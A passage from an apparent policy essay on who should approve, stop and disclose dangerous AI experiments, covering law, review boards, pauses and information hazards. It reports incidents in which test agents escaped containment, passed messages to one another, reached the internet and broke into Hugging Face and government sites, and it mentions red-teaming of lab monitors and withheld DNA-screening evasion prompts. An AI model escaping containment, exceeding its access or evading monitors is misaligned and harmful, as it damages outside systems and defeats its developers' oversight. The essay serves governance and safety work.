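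The exemption in Article 2(8) does not cover "testing in real world conditions". The Act defines this as a temporary trial of an AI system for its intended purpose, run to gather data and check that the system meets the rules. An agent that escapes by accident and attacks live servers hardly fits that definition, even though the attack happens in the real world.

The contrary reading fits the Act's purpose better, because the companies' reading leaves the public least protected while a model is least understood. But the exemption is explicit and the Commission's guidelines do not bind the courts, so the companies could well win.

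By mid-October, the European Commission had reportedly asked OpenAI and Anthropic how they test and contain their models. On December 4, Reuters cited a Bloomberg report that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of both companies as soon as that month. The Commission's power to inspect and fine providers of these models began only on August 2, 2026, after the attack on Hugging Face, so it may find later incidents easier to pursue.

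### The White House accord

On September 29, 2026, AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. Duball calls it a self-regulatory framework in *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*. The administration uses "Super Intelligence" to mean AI in general, so the accord is not limited to future, more powerful systems.

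Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31, according to *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (Reuters, 2026). Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by January 31, 2027.

Auditors will therefore be in place a month before the standards they might use. The accord could still become the most direct source of containment rules in the United States if the standards cover things like internet access and the authority to stop a test. OpenAI's failure in June and July was largely a failure of internal control, since its staff saw the warnings and the tests continued. The accord's weakness is enforcement, because it is voluntary and carries no fine. A company that ignores it may embarrass itself and could face a claim that it misled the public.

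### Why the life-sciences policy leaves AI mostly alone

The US policy of July 2026 on high-risk life-science research exempts most purely computational work. It was designed to control experiments on biological agents through laboratory committees and federal grants, and computational studies involve no such agents. The exemption covers much of what AI companies do in biology. For example, when OpenAI trained gpt-oss to be as useful as possible to a biological attacker, it altered no organism and had no federal grant that the policy's funding ban could have blocked.

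A study loses the exemption once it involves laboratory work. Suppose an AI company pays a university to test whether novices with a chatbot can alter a virus. If the university receives federal funding for life-science research, it must review the project even though the company is paying for it. If the company uses its own laboratory and takes no federal money, the government encourages it to review the project but doesn't require it. If a federal grant funds the trial, the trial must pass the same checks as any other grant-funded experiment.

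Whether the policy covers a model therefore depends on what happens to the model's output. An agent that designs a DNA fragment is doing computational work, but a laboratory that then orders the fragment and puts it into a virus is doing an experiment.

### When a test breaks into someone else's computer

Ordinary computer-crime law does not exempt research, but it usually requires a guilty state of mind. The main US statute, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986, punishes people who knowingly or intentionally access a computer without authorisation. Under Justice Department policy, prosecutors must be ready to prove that the defendant knew the facts that made the access unauthorised. No one at OpenAI or Anthropic is known to have told a model to attack an outside company.

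Leonard Bailey, a former head of a Justice Department cybersecurity unit, said he would not consider a charge under the current statute (Johnson, 2026, *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks*). Kiran Raj, another former department official, took a similar view because he thought it would be hard to attribute an agent's intention to the company that built it (Tucker, 2026, *Autonomous AI hacks raise thorny questions of legal accountability*).

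Others think that each new incident weakens this defence. Elimu Kajunju, a lawyer specialising in AI and cybersecurity, told Johnson that only the first company to have such an accident could say it did not know what its models might do. Michael Zweiback, a former federal cybercrime prosecutor, told Tucker that the department has statutes it could use against a company that tests its agents recklessly. The 1986 law makes it an offence to cause damage recklessly, but only if the access was intentional. If Kajunju is right, a company would have known that an escape was possible, but not necessarily that its agents were breaking into a particular company.

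A prosecution looks unlikely for now. FBI director Kash Patel suggested to Congress in September that the bureau would focus on people who build models to commit crimes. Mills (2026), in *AI Agents Hacking Escapes CFAA Charges Due to 1986 Law*, reported in mid-October that no one had filed criminal charges over OpenAI's incidents, and that Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy had introduced a bill to extend the CFAA to "AI agent operators". A British prosecution of a tester such as AISI would face much the same difficulty, because the basic offence in the Computer Misuse Act 1990 requires the person to know that the access is unauthorised.

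Civil law is more promising. On September 29, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, a non-profit, sued OpenAI under California's computer-crime statute. The suit relies on a state law, in effect since January, that bars developers and users of AI from arguing that it "autonomously caused the harm" (Bot Mutiny, *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach*, 2026). OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit". The new law removes one defence, but the computer-crime statute still requires the defendant to have acted knowingly. The non-profit may also have to explain how it was harmed, since the agents broke into Hugging Face's systems rather than its own.

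The office of California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened an investigation in September and served a subpoena soon afterwards, around the time that news reports described a Federal Trade Commission inquiry into OpenAI and other developers. Bonta sued OpenAI in November (Huo, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*). The first page of the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's unfair-competition and public-nuisance laws rather than SB 53. The complaint alleges that OpenAI misled the public about its sandboxes and monitoring, and that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because the company used a flawed environment to test models it knew to be dangerous.

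This approach avoids the question of whether anyone meant to hack Hugging Face. The state can argue that OpenAI's testing endangered the public and that its assurances were false, and can ask a court to order changes and impose penalties. The complaint also alleges that OpenAI admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing but refused to give details of all the incidents. OpenAI can contest these allegations, and it is unclear how serious most of the 80 incidents were. If the allegations are accurate, the state learned the number through an investigation, not through the incident-reporting system it had set up a year earlier.

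### A British licence for tests that would otherwise be crimes

In one area, the law forbids testing for a dangerous capability. In Britain it is a crime to make or possess indecent images of children, including images generated by AI. A developer could not safely test whether its image model could produce them, because a successful test would create illegal material. The authorities could act only after offenders had made and shared such images.

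In November 2025 the UK government proposed an amendment to its Crime and Policing Bill that would let ministers authorise chosen testers, such as AI developers and child-protection organisations, to check whether a model can generate child sexual abuse images and whether its safeguards work. The government said it would bring in experts to design conditions for the work, including protection for sensitive data, measures to stop illegal material from leaking, and support for the people who have to look at it. The scheme also covers extreme pornography and intimate images made without consent.

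The authorisation covers only particular people and a particular purpose, so it does not create a general right to do research with illegal images. It also doesn't oblige any developer to have its model tested. The NSPCC, a British children's charity, objected to this and called for testing to be mandatory.

A similar licence for hacking tests would need a different legal basis. British testers want authorisation because without it they would risk prosecution as soon as the model complied. A company breaks no such law by letting an agent attack computers the company owns, so it has no reason to apply for a licence unless a legislature makes unlicensed testing illegal.

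## Who should approve a dangerous AI experiment, and when should it stop?

No law requires AI companies to get permission for dangerous tests, so they approve their own. OpenAI and Anthropic have published detailed rules for deciding whether to release a model. Their rules for experiments before release are much less detailed, and OpenAI wrote most of its experiment rules only after its agents had broken into Hugging Face.

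### How OpenAI and Anthropic decide today

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* has no step for approving a particular experiment. OpenAI wrote it to comply with California's law and the EU's code, and it mainly covers models already available to the public. It applies to internal use only in some cases, where a model might get around its oversight. A group of company leaders called the Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, and OpenAI "may" ask outside experts to help the group judge a proposed release.

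OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, an older voluntary policy, applies earlier in a model's development. A model at its High level needs safeguards before release. One at the Critical level also needs them during development, even if the company never plans to release it. OpenAI gave its first Critical rating, for hacking, to Astra in September 2026 (OpenAI, *Path to Astra*). Such levels are hard to apply because someone has to guess a model's ability before running the tests that measure it. OpenAI's chief scientist said the company was not monitoring the model that escaped in July because it had underestimated what the model could do (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*).

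In late September, OpenAI published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, a set of guidelines that comes closer to reviewing experiments. OpenAI argues that developers should have structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally this would be a safety case, an evidence-based argument about risk of the kind used in aviation and nuclear power, though OpenAI concedes that it will be hard to make safety cases as rigorous for AI as they are in those industries. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) had already proposed that developers use them to explain why a system is safe enough to develop or deploy.

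卜's *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则* describes a procedure that begins with a safety case covering the model's training, isolation and monitoring. Another member of the team then writes a dissent looking for holes in the argument, and the training team has to answer it. Senior leaders review the case, including the head or a vice-president of research, the head of safety and the chief scientist. Any one of them can veto the run.

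Giving each approver a veto makes a run more likely to be refused. Suppose a quarter of qualified people would refuse a given run. If three qualified people judge it independently, the chance that at least one refuses is 1 − 0.75³, or 58%. If refusal took a majority, the chance would be only 16%. Executives working towards the same launch date will not judge independently, so the true difference is probably smaller.

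The guidelines apply to frontier training runs, but the agents that attacked Hugging Face were taking a test, so it is unclear whether a similar test would need a safety case today. A company can also reorganise its reviewers whenever it likes. In August the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks. According to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026), OpenAI disputes this and says the team still exists. Outsiders cannot easily tell who is right, which is a problem for any system that depends on internal review.

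Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the chief executive and a designated employee, the Responsible Scaling Officer, decide whether the company's risk assessment is adequate and whether development or release may go ahead. They then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body with some oversight of the process. The board and trust need to approve the assessment only if the case for going ahead depends heavily on the claim that Anthropic's models add little to the risk from other companies' models.

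Anthropic ties these decisions to its Risk Reports, which it publishes every three to six months. The reports cover released models and any internal models that pose significantly greater risks than earlier ones. The policy has no separate approval for individual experiments, so a hacking test could start and finish between two reports.

Anthropic's outside reviewers get a lot of information, but late. They receive the Risk Report with only the redactions that the law requires or that protect the company's legal rights, and they publish their comments. They cannot have a financial interest in Anthropic. The company must use such a reviewer if a heavily redacted report covers a model that can automate AI research or dramatically speed it up. Anthropic says the trust has also been able to request a review since April.

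OpenAI has started to involve outside assessors earlier. In November it announced that Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire would assess its models' alignment, safeguards and monitoring from a secure environment on its premises. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* includes protocols for disputes, conflicts of interest and publication. On-site assessors might have heard about the message board in May. But under the September guidelines, OpenAI's own executives hold the vetoes.

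### Four ways to organise a review

A company could keep review in-house or hand it to an independent board. Governments could require a licence, and funders or insurers could make review a condition of funding or coverage. The table compares these designs. "Secrecy" means how well each would keep dangerous details from spreading.

| | Expertise | Independence | Speed | Secrecy | Reach over private money |
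|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internal committee | Knows the model best | Weak | Days | Strong | Only companies that set one up |
| Independent board | Good, from a small pool | Depends on who appoints and pays it | Weeks | Weaker, unless members read files on site | Needs a contract or a law |
| Government licence | Uneven | Free of the company, open to political pressure | Slowest | Good with security clearances | Everyone in the country |
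| Funder or insurer | Weak at first | Mixed | Weeks | Weaker | Only companies that need the money or cover |

An internal committee has the best access to information, but this helps only if staff share what they know with it. OpenAI's leaders restarted the hacking tests in July without knowing what their own colleagues had seen in May. Members also depend on the company for their jobs. Greene and colleagues heard anecdotally that committees approve nearly every project even in universities, where commercial pressure is lower.

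An independent board could refuse an experiment without fear of being fired, provided that the company does not choose its members or control its budget. P3CO's review group saw only the proposals that a funding agency sent it, and the agency could reject its advice. This suggests that an AI board would also need to look for cases itself and have the power to block experiments.

Of the four, only licensing reliably covers privately funded work. Laboratories that hold the most dangerous pathogens must register and accept inspections, whoever pays for the work. *AI and biosecurity* (Bloomfield, Pannu and colleagues, 2024) gives another precedent, which is that American drug companies must follow ethical standards in human trials if they want to use the results to get a drug approved. Licensing each AI experiment would be far too slow. It would be more practical to license the organisation and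 its test facilities, then let a faster body approve the experiments.

Funder review worked in virology, to the extent it did, because the government was paying. An AI company's investors could demand a review, but they also profit when a model launches on time. Insurers have a clearer interest in preventing accidents, but they would struggle to set premiums because the few known escapes give almost no idea how bad the worst one could be. A policy also has a maximum payout, so an insurer has little financial reason to care about damage beyond it, including the catastrophes that make these experiments worth reviewing.

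The best arrangement probably combines a law requiring facilities to be licensed, an independent board that must approve the most dangerous experiments, and internal committees that handle the rest. Until such a law exists, a company could bind itself by contract to accept a board's refusals.

### Should dual-use review cover companies and computers?

The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security has proposed something similar for biology. In *Artificial Intelligence and Biotechnology (AIxBio)*, it urges Congress to extend federal dual-use oversight to computational research and the private sector. The US policy of July 2026 leaves both largely outside that oversight.

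Bloomfield and colleagues proposed giving a federal agency the power to evaluate advanced biological models before release and to impose safety measures, regardless of who funded the models. This power would cover only models trained on biological data with very large amounts of computing, or on especially sensitive data with less. They warned that trying to control a vast range of AI research would probably do more harm than good.

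In *Examining Biosecurity at the Intersection of AI and Biology* (December 2025), Pannu asked Congress to let the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) define which abilities of biological AI models are of concern. CAISI would revise the definitions at least every six months. She also wanted it to develop ways to evaluate these models before development and before release. She noted that AI companies can report their safety tests to CAISI but are not federally required to.

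The main weakness of the 2024 proposal is timing, because a check before release comes after the company has removed the safeguards, done the harmful training and run the tests. Such a check would also have missed the unreleased research model that attacked Hugging Face. Pannu's request to evaluate models before development suits the problem better, but it still covers models and not the experiments that people run on them.

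One good objection to any outside review is delay. The new life-science board aims to give its advice within 90 days, and an AI company may have replaced the model by then. A slow review could also leave a dangerous model untested while employees are already using it. These are strong reasons not to copy the 90-day timetable, and a board that cannot answer within about two weeks should probably not review these experiments.

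Outside reviewers also increase the risk of leaks. A good application describes how to make a model more dangerous, so it could cause harm if leaked. The company could reduce this risk by letting reviewers read the application only on its premises, as OpenAI does with its assessors, but each additional reader would still add some risk.

Keeping reviewers independent of the companies they review may be harder. Few people understand both frontier models and the relevant weapons or hacking skills, and many of them work for AI companies, used to work for them, or depend on them for access. Anthropic tries to avoid reviewers whose revenue and reputation depend entirely on working with it and similar companies. That rule excludes the worst conflicts, but a reviewer that gets half its income from these companies could still pass. Funding the board through a government levy on all large developers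 would be safer than charging fees to the company under review.

Strict rules could also drive the work abroad, though this risk may be smaller for the largest models. Bloomfield and colleagues found that American authors had helped build 18 of the 20 biological models trained with the most computing power. That count is from 2024 and doesn't cover general-purpose models, so it is only weak reassurance.

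### What should trigger a review?

A list of topics would be a poor trigger. Listing "biology" would catch thousands of harmless quiz questions, and listing "hacking" would miss the incidents in which Claude misused real websites during ordinary work. Virology's list of 15 agents had the same fault. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares, 2026) rates risk by combining what a model can do, who has access to it and what the consequences could be. It rates protein design as a moderate risk by itself but a higher one if the user can also order DNA or let the model run experiments.

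The trigger should therefore be what an experiment could produce or reach. An experiment would need the board's approval if any of these applied:

- it could give a model a harmful ability that people cannot already get from models they can download or buy
- it removes safeguards from a model stronger than any that is publicly available without them
- the model could reach people, computers or laboratory equipment outside the test
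- it will leave behind material that others could reuse in an attack, such as training data, a scaffold or altered weights

The approval form should cover the experiment's method, including whether the team will train the model on examples of the harmful task or reward it for succeeding. A yes to either would be enough to require review. Most of the other answers would be facts about the set-up that an engineer can check. A form based on outcomes would require researchers to predict whether a harmful ability might appear, and virology has had serious trouble with a similar standard, "reasonably anticipated."

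OpenAI's biological training of gpt-oss and AISI's tests with the internet switched on would both have needed approval under these rules. Højmark and colleagues' models with preferences about quotation marks would not have needed it. Anthropic would have wrongly declared that its hacking tests had no outside connection, but it would still have had to apply for approval because it had switched off safeguards on strong models.

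The board could not review every run, because Anthropic alone reviewed 141,006 of them in July. It should instead approve a standard procedure that a company can use many times. The approval would lapse when the company switched to a more capable model or changed what the model could access. Under this rule, AISI would have had to reconsider its internet policy.

Some results will still be unexpectedly dangerous, as the mousepox result was. A team that gets one should stop the experiment, report the result and apply for approval to continue. Unlike the 2026 life-science policy, the rules should not penalise a team that recognises the danger late but reports it honestly.

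### One application, from purpose to stopping conditions

Suppose a company has trained a new model and plans to publish its weights in two months. Its safety team wants to fine-tune a copy to find out the most help the model could give someone planning a biological attack. The board must approve both the harmful training and the weights left over from it.

The board should first ask for a narrower purpose than measuring "worst-case ability", which has no clear stopping point because more money and data can always make a model a little more capable. The team should describe a particular attacker, as Wallace and colleagues did, and spend no more than that attacker could.

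The board should next consider the decision that the experiment will inform, which here is whether to publish the weights. The company should state in advance what result would make it keep them private. For example, it might promise to withhold them if the trained copy beats the best downloadable model by more than five points on an agreed set of tests. The board should also insist on a fixed upper limit on the score, because a series of published models, each four points better than the last, would never cross the five-point threshold. If the managers would publish whatever the result, the board should refuse the experiment, because it would create a hazard without affecting the decision.

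The team must then explain why safer tests are not enough. It should start with a helpful-only copy of the model and harmless laboratory tasks. Bloomfield and colleagues suggest testing whether AI-controlled robots could independently build a benign pathogen as a stand-in for a dangerous one. If the model does badly on much easier tasks, the company can stop testing.

If a safeguard does well in tests of the published model, there is a good case for harmful training to see whether the dangerous ability can be restored. The developers of Evo 2, a model trained on DNA, left viruses known to infect humans out of its training data. Other researchers later restored a modest part of the missing ability by training the model further, as Chan and colleagues describe. Testing only the published version would not have shown that this was possible.

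To contain the trained copy, the team can give it a saved collection of web pages instead of the live internet. It should have no connection to DNA suppliers or laboratory robots. The company should run the copy on machines separated from its other systems, give access to a few named people, and have someone outside the team watch the network traffic. The team should use existing question sets wherever it can, because it would have to guard any new set of harmful examples.

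By default, the company should delete the trained weights once the board has accepted the results, including the intermediate versions saved during training, and a second person should confirm that they are gone. If an auditor may need to check the work, the company could instead lock the weights away until a fixed date. If the company then publishes the original model, anyone with the training data could repeat the experiment even after the weights are deleted, so the data needs the same protection as the weights.

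The team should decide what it will disclose and to whom before it knows the result, so that nobody can withhold an awkward one. The board would see everything, and the public would learn at least that the test took place and what the company decided.

Finally, the application should list what will end the experiment early:

- the copy passes the limit at which the company would withhold the weights
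- it contacts anything outside the test
- the monitoring fails
- it produces a dangerous method that a specialist does not recognise from published work
- anyone outside the named group gains access to the weights or training data

A team could easily forget to stop at the limit, because researchers want to know how far an ability goes. But once the company knows it will not publish, further training only makes the copy more dangerous.

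The board should approve the harmless tests immediately and ask the team to report the results before any harmful training. If the company planned to keep the model closed, the board should refuse the harmful training unless a capable thief could plausibly steal the weights.

### Which experiments should the board refuse?

The board should refuse an experiment if no likely attacker could produce the harmful ability without the company's help. This rule is the AI counterpart of NIH's 2013 requirement that an H5N1 virus be one that could arise in nature.

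The board should also refuse tests in which success would itself be a dangerous discovery. Specialists already know the answers to a test about a known pathogen. But nobody has yet created mirror life, and in December 2024 scientists called for a moratorium on research into it. Chan and colleagues report that experts expect AI to help overcome the remaining obstacles. A developer might reasonably want to know whether its model could, but if the model succeeded, the transcript would contain a solution that no one had before. The developer can learn nearly as much by testing related skills on harmless molecules.

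Two kinds of hacking test belong on the same list: attacks on real systems whose owners have not agreed to them, and tests on the live internet of whether a model can copy itself to new computers. Testers can answer most of the same questions on a closed network, which they can shut down.

Some researchers will object that refusing experiments leaves everyone ignorant of the worst risks. They may occasionally be right, as Subbarao was when the 2014 pause stopped her from developing mice for testing MERS treatments. The board should be able to make exceptions, but it should publish its reasons and should not make an exception merely because a rival might do the experiment first.

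### What should stop the work at once?

Approval should end automatically if one of its assumptions turns out to be false. Under OpenAI's September guidelines, the company is meant to begin pausing every affected training run immediately if someone finds a new security flaw that could invalidate a safety case. The same should apply to tests. A message between agents that are supposed to be working separately should be enough to pause a test, because it means the isolation has failed, even if nothing has reached the internet.

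AI developers can now stop experiments quite quickly. In November, OpenAI said it trains its models without internet access and automatically stops the work if monitoring detects that a model has got online. It can also cut off a research job's output within 35 seconds of an order, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). Staff have 30 minutes to dismiss a serious alert, which is about 50 times as long. If a model contacts an outside system, the experiment should stop automatically, and people should investigate afterwards.

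Any staff member on duty should be able to stop a test, and the person who wants the results should not decide when it restarts. OpenAI now holds the leaders of a training run responsible for its safety case and for responding to incidents, and it counts this in their performance reviews. That could make them more careful, but it could also make them reluctant to call something an incident, so the power to restart should belong to the board.

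### Should training stop when the tests do?

Anthropic halted all its hacking tests on the day it began its review in July. Halting for a few days was clearly sensible, but a long halt is riskier if the company keeps training its models, because they may gain abilities that nobody is measuring.

Suppose a company tests a model every four weeks, and the test always detects a dangerous ability if the model has one. An ability that appears at a random moment will go unnoticed for two weeks on average. If the company stops testing for 12 weeks but keeps training, the average rises to six weeks. Employees may be using the model throughout that time, and when tests resume, it will be more capable than the model the company designed its containment for.

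In August, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on models intended for release. It also kept its largest planned run on hold while it continued smaller training and evaluations to gather evidence about safety, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks*. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* gives two reasons, the Hugging Face attack and early signs that Astra might reach the Critical level.

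The pause led to new compulsory monitoring for training OpenAI's most capable models, which adds about 20% to the computing cost. But the problem continued, and OpenAI later paused training again after its agents probed government websites in unexpected ways, the second pause in three months, according to KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites*. The second pause may mean that the first, at two weeks, was too short, that the company had become more willing to stop, or both.

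There is a serious case for pausing training and testing together. OpenAI's agents first left messages for one another and reached the internet during training, two months before the attack. Stopping only the tests would have left that danger in place. A company that cannot contain its present model has no good reason to build a stronger one, and further tests of the present one may also endanger outsiders. Pausing both would also give managers a strong incentive to fix the containment quickly. OpenAI has since said that it paused both training and evaluation of its most capable models, and that this put it at a competitive disadvantage (*OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI*, 2026).

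The usual argument against pausing is that competitors would continue. Anthropic's first scaling policy committed it to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. The company rewrote that policy in February 2026. It now argues that if one developer paused while others went ahead, those with the weakest protections would set the pace, and careful developers would lose the ability to do safety research. Anthropic can still choose to pause, and it promises to delay a highly capable model if it both has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one and cannot yet make a strong case that it has contained the risk of catastrophe.

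Virology gives this argument some support, since Fouchier could restart part of his work with Dutch money while American-funded colleagues waited. But the argument is about long pauses, and stopping training for two weeks is unlikely to hand the field to a careless rival. If the argument justified continuing whatever happened, every stopping rule would be useless. *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) reports that in September Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, discussed coordinating a voluntary pause with rival companies. A coordinated pause would reduce the competitive disadvantage of stopping, though each company would need some way to check that the others had stopped.

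A company that loses control of a test should therefore stop training the model involved, and should not release it or expand its internal use for the time being. It can keep testing older or weaker models, whose behaviour it can contain, to find out what went wrong. It should resume testing the affected model before training it further, because it needs the results to decide whether more training is safe.

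## What should AI labs disclose, and to whom?

Outsiders can check a company's decisions about a dangerous test only if they know what happened in it, and they do not all need to know the same things. A customer wants to know whether a model is safe to use, while a business whose database an agent has entered needs the logs. There are four kinds of information to consider:

- results, meaning what a test found and what the company concluded
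- methods, meaning how the testers drew out an ability, trained the model or contained it
- materials, meaning datasets, prompts and model weights that someone could reuse
- incidents, meaning what went wrong and whom it affected

Someone must also be able to pass withheld details to the people who need them, which nobody could do in the H5N1 dispute.

### Results that outsiders can check

A true result can still mislead, as when gpt-oss scored zero on biological questions only because it refused to answer. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, proposed a reporting standard to prevent this. They consulted 23 experts from government, civil society, universities and AI companies, and limited the first version to question-and-answer tests of chemical and biological ability. To follow it, a company answers roughly two dozen questions in six groups:

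- **Threat:** which ability the test concerns, what score would be alarming or reassuring, and a sample question
- **Scoring:** how many questions there were, who or what graded them, and how far the graders agreed
- **Elicitation:** the exact model version, which safeguards were on, and how the testers drew out its best performance
- **Performance:** typical or best scores, the uncertainty, and results under other conditions
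- **Human comparison:** who else took the test and how the testers recruited them, or why a comparison would not make sense
- **Interpretation:** what the company concluded, what evidence would have changed its mind, how long staff had to study the results before release, and whether anyone disagreed

The questions about interpretation are probably the most valuable, because they make it harder to move a threshold after seeing the score. But STREAM covers only the quality of reporting. A company could get full marks by answering every question about a poor test, though readers could at least see that it was poor.

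Companies were far from this standard in June 2025, when Ho and Berg, writing for the research group Epoch AI, examined their reports. Readers could understand the published question sets, which made up about 40% of Anthropic's biological tests, 50% of OpenAI's and 80% of Google DeepMind's. For the other tests, the reports often left out how the company had elicited the model's abilities, whether it had tried hard enough, and who had tried to provoke harmful behaviour. Ho and Berg concluded that they could do little more than trust the companies' claims.

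Some of these gaps may have been justified. For example, the scoring guide for a trial in planning a biological attack could amount to a list of the steps in a good plan. But the highest possible score, which Anthropic also left out, would hardly help an attacker. Ho and Berg doubted that information hazards fully explained the gaps.

Under STREAM, a company can leave genuinely sensitive details out of its public report if it shows them to an independent body, such as a government AI security institute, and publishes that body's statement. Readers still can't check those details themselves, but they don't have to rely only on the company selling the model.

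Other labs need results they can compare with their own. Ho and Berg pointed out that outsiders could not tell how OpenAI's o4-mini would have done in Anthropic's weapons-planning trial, although the two companies' models were about equally capable overall. An outside tester could give every company's model the same private test and publish the scores but not the questions.

Publishing evidence that a model has a dangerous capability may attract people who want to misuse it. If the model is already on sale, anyone can try, so the lab has good reason to fix the safeguards before publishing. The risk is smaller for a model nobody outside the lab can use, and the public still needs to know if a company is building something dangerous.

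### Three ways to keep material behind a gate

SecureBio published the design and results of *ABC-Bench*, its test of computer-based biological work, but left out one prompt from the task in which an agent tries to get past the screening of DNA orders. The researchers had worded the prompt to hide its purpose. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 still refused every time, while Gemini 3.1 Pro and two open-weight models mostly did not refuse. Withholding the prompt was justified because anyone who had it could use it on those models.

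SecureBio's other main defence of publishing is less convincing. Its impact statement says that the tasks test abilities "already documented in public literature". That is true of two of the three tasks, but the results section says that screening evasion has no published protocol. Safety therefore depends mostly on withholding the prompt for that task, which is a weak safeguard because the paper still explains what the task involves and how the scoring works. SecureBio itself controls access to the prompt. AI companies have used the benchmark before releasing models, but other researchers cannot repeat the screening evasion part of the study from the paper alone.

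Bruce Wittmann, Eric Horvitz and colleagues, a team led from Microsoft, used AI protein-design tools to rewrite the sequences of toxins and other dangerous proteins, working entirely on a computer. They found that DNA suppliers' screening software missed many of the new versions. They told the software's makers and worked with them on a fix before publishing the finding in *Science* in October 2025.

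The sensitive data and code went to the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), a non-profit that sorts the material into tiers by hazard. Applicants state who they are, where they work and why they want it. Biosecurity experts review each request, and successful applicants sign an agreement on how they will use the material. This system closely resembles the restricted channel that NSABB called urgent in 2012. It protects the rewritten sequences from casual misuse while still allowing access for people who build defences. IBBIS is more independent than a company guarding its own data, although one of the paper's authors works there.

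Both teams created their material before deciding who could access it. *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, 2026) argues that scientists should make this decision before they collect data. It proposes five Biosecurity Data Levels (BDLs) for data that could train biological AI models. These levels do not correspond to laboratory biosafety levels, despite the similar name.

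| Level | What a model could learn from the data | Proposed access |
|---|---|---|
| BDL-0 | Anything not covered below, which is most of biology | Open |
| BDL-1 | General patterns in viruses that infect animals, plants and other organisms with complex cells | Managed, with logs and download limits |
| BDL-2 | Traits such as host range, in virus families that could cause pandemics in animals | Users with verified identities |
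| BDL-3 | Traits such as transmissibility, in virus families likely to infect people | Approved uses, in a secure computing environment |
| BDL-4 | What makes variants of potential pandemic viruses worse than known natural strains | As for BDL-3, after advance screening |

In a secure computing environment, researchers bring their software to the data, and only checked results leave. If they train a model there on the most hazardous data, its weights stay inside too.

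The case for controlling data is that computing power is widely available, while good measurements of pathogens are expensive and take expertise to produce. There is also some evidence that the data matters. Leaving viral proteins out of the training data for ESM3, a protein-design model, noticeably reduced its performance on tasks involving viruses.

But the scheme covers only new data, and some models already predict how well a virus will do from its genetic sequence alone. If that approach keeps improving, a model could use public sequences to learn much of what the upper levels protect. The draft definitions also rely on the phrase "reasonably anticipated", which Bloomfield and colleagues criticise as vague in older policies. They want a board to replace it with specific virus families, types of data and quantities.

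Congress would set up that board as an independent Pathogen Data Board, and its rules would also apply to privately funded scientists. Researchers would classify their data before collecting any, and a local or regional committee would check the classification by a guaranteed deadline. The board would review the most worrying experiments itself, and researchers could appeal to an independent body. Restrictions would lift for any pathogen causing a serious outbreak. Unlike SecureBio and IBBIS, which protect the products of single studies, this system would protect a whole class of data and give rejected applicants a way to contest the decision.

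AI labs could borrow parts of all three. A set of harmful training examples is like the data in the upper levels, because it is hard to produce and easy to reuse. A lab should never post one publicly, and should share it only through an organization like IBBIS. A secure computing environment also suits tests between companies, since one company could query another's model without either side handing over its files. Nobody outside the lab needs the weights of a model trained to do serious harm. Sharing mild model organisms can be useful, as it was when Redwood Research shared its test-cheating models with another team.

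### Which methods to share

The public needs only an outline of a dangerous method, like the one Wallace and colleagues gave, to judge whether the test was serious. A regulator or review board should be able to read everything, as the journal's reviewers could with MegaSyn.

Labs should share their containment and monitoring methods widely, because an agent that escapes from one company can attack anyone, but they should withhold the details of weaknesses that nobody has repaired yet. METR reports that one of its staff spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's monitoring systems early in 2026, and that a METR employee and a Redwood employee later did the same at OpenAI. They found new vulnerabilities in both cases. Publishing the details of such vulnerabilities too early would help human attackers, and perhaps also future models trained on them. Labs can still tell each other early which general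 kind of monitor failed.

### Secrecy that also serves the company

Companies can use the same arguments to protect themselves. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the best-documented case of a company deciding how much of an outside safety assessment the public may read, although it concerned the speed of Anthropic's research rather than a dangerous test.

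METR had unusually good access to Anthropic. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks, held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on computing, headcount and the use of AI. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, and that AI was responsible for most of the acceleration.

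Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information, but METR could disclose that Anthropic had done so and whether its own findings depended on what was missing. Anthropic let METR state its main conclusions about risk but redacted what METR called "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

The public evidence is weaker than the conclusion. It relies heavily on an index of benchmark scores, which METR found had been rising 1.9 times as fast as before. Other reasonable analyses gave anything from 1.1 to 2.9 times, and including other developers' models gave 1.4. A reader could fairly doubt that the pace of progress had doubled. METR had also seen the redacted evidence, but it acknowledged that much of it had several plausible interpretations, so outsiders cannot assume that it would settle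 the matter.

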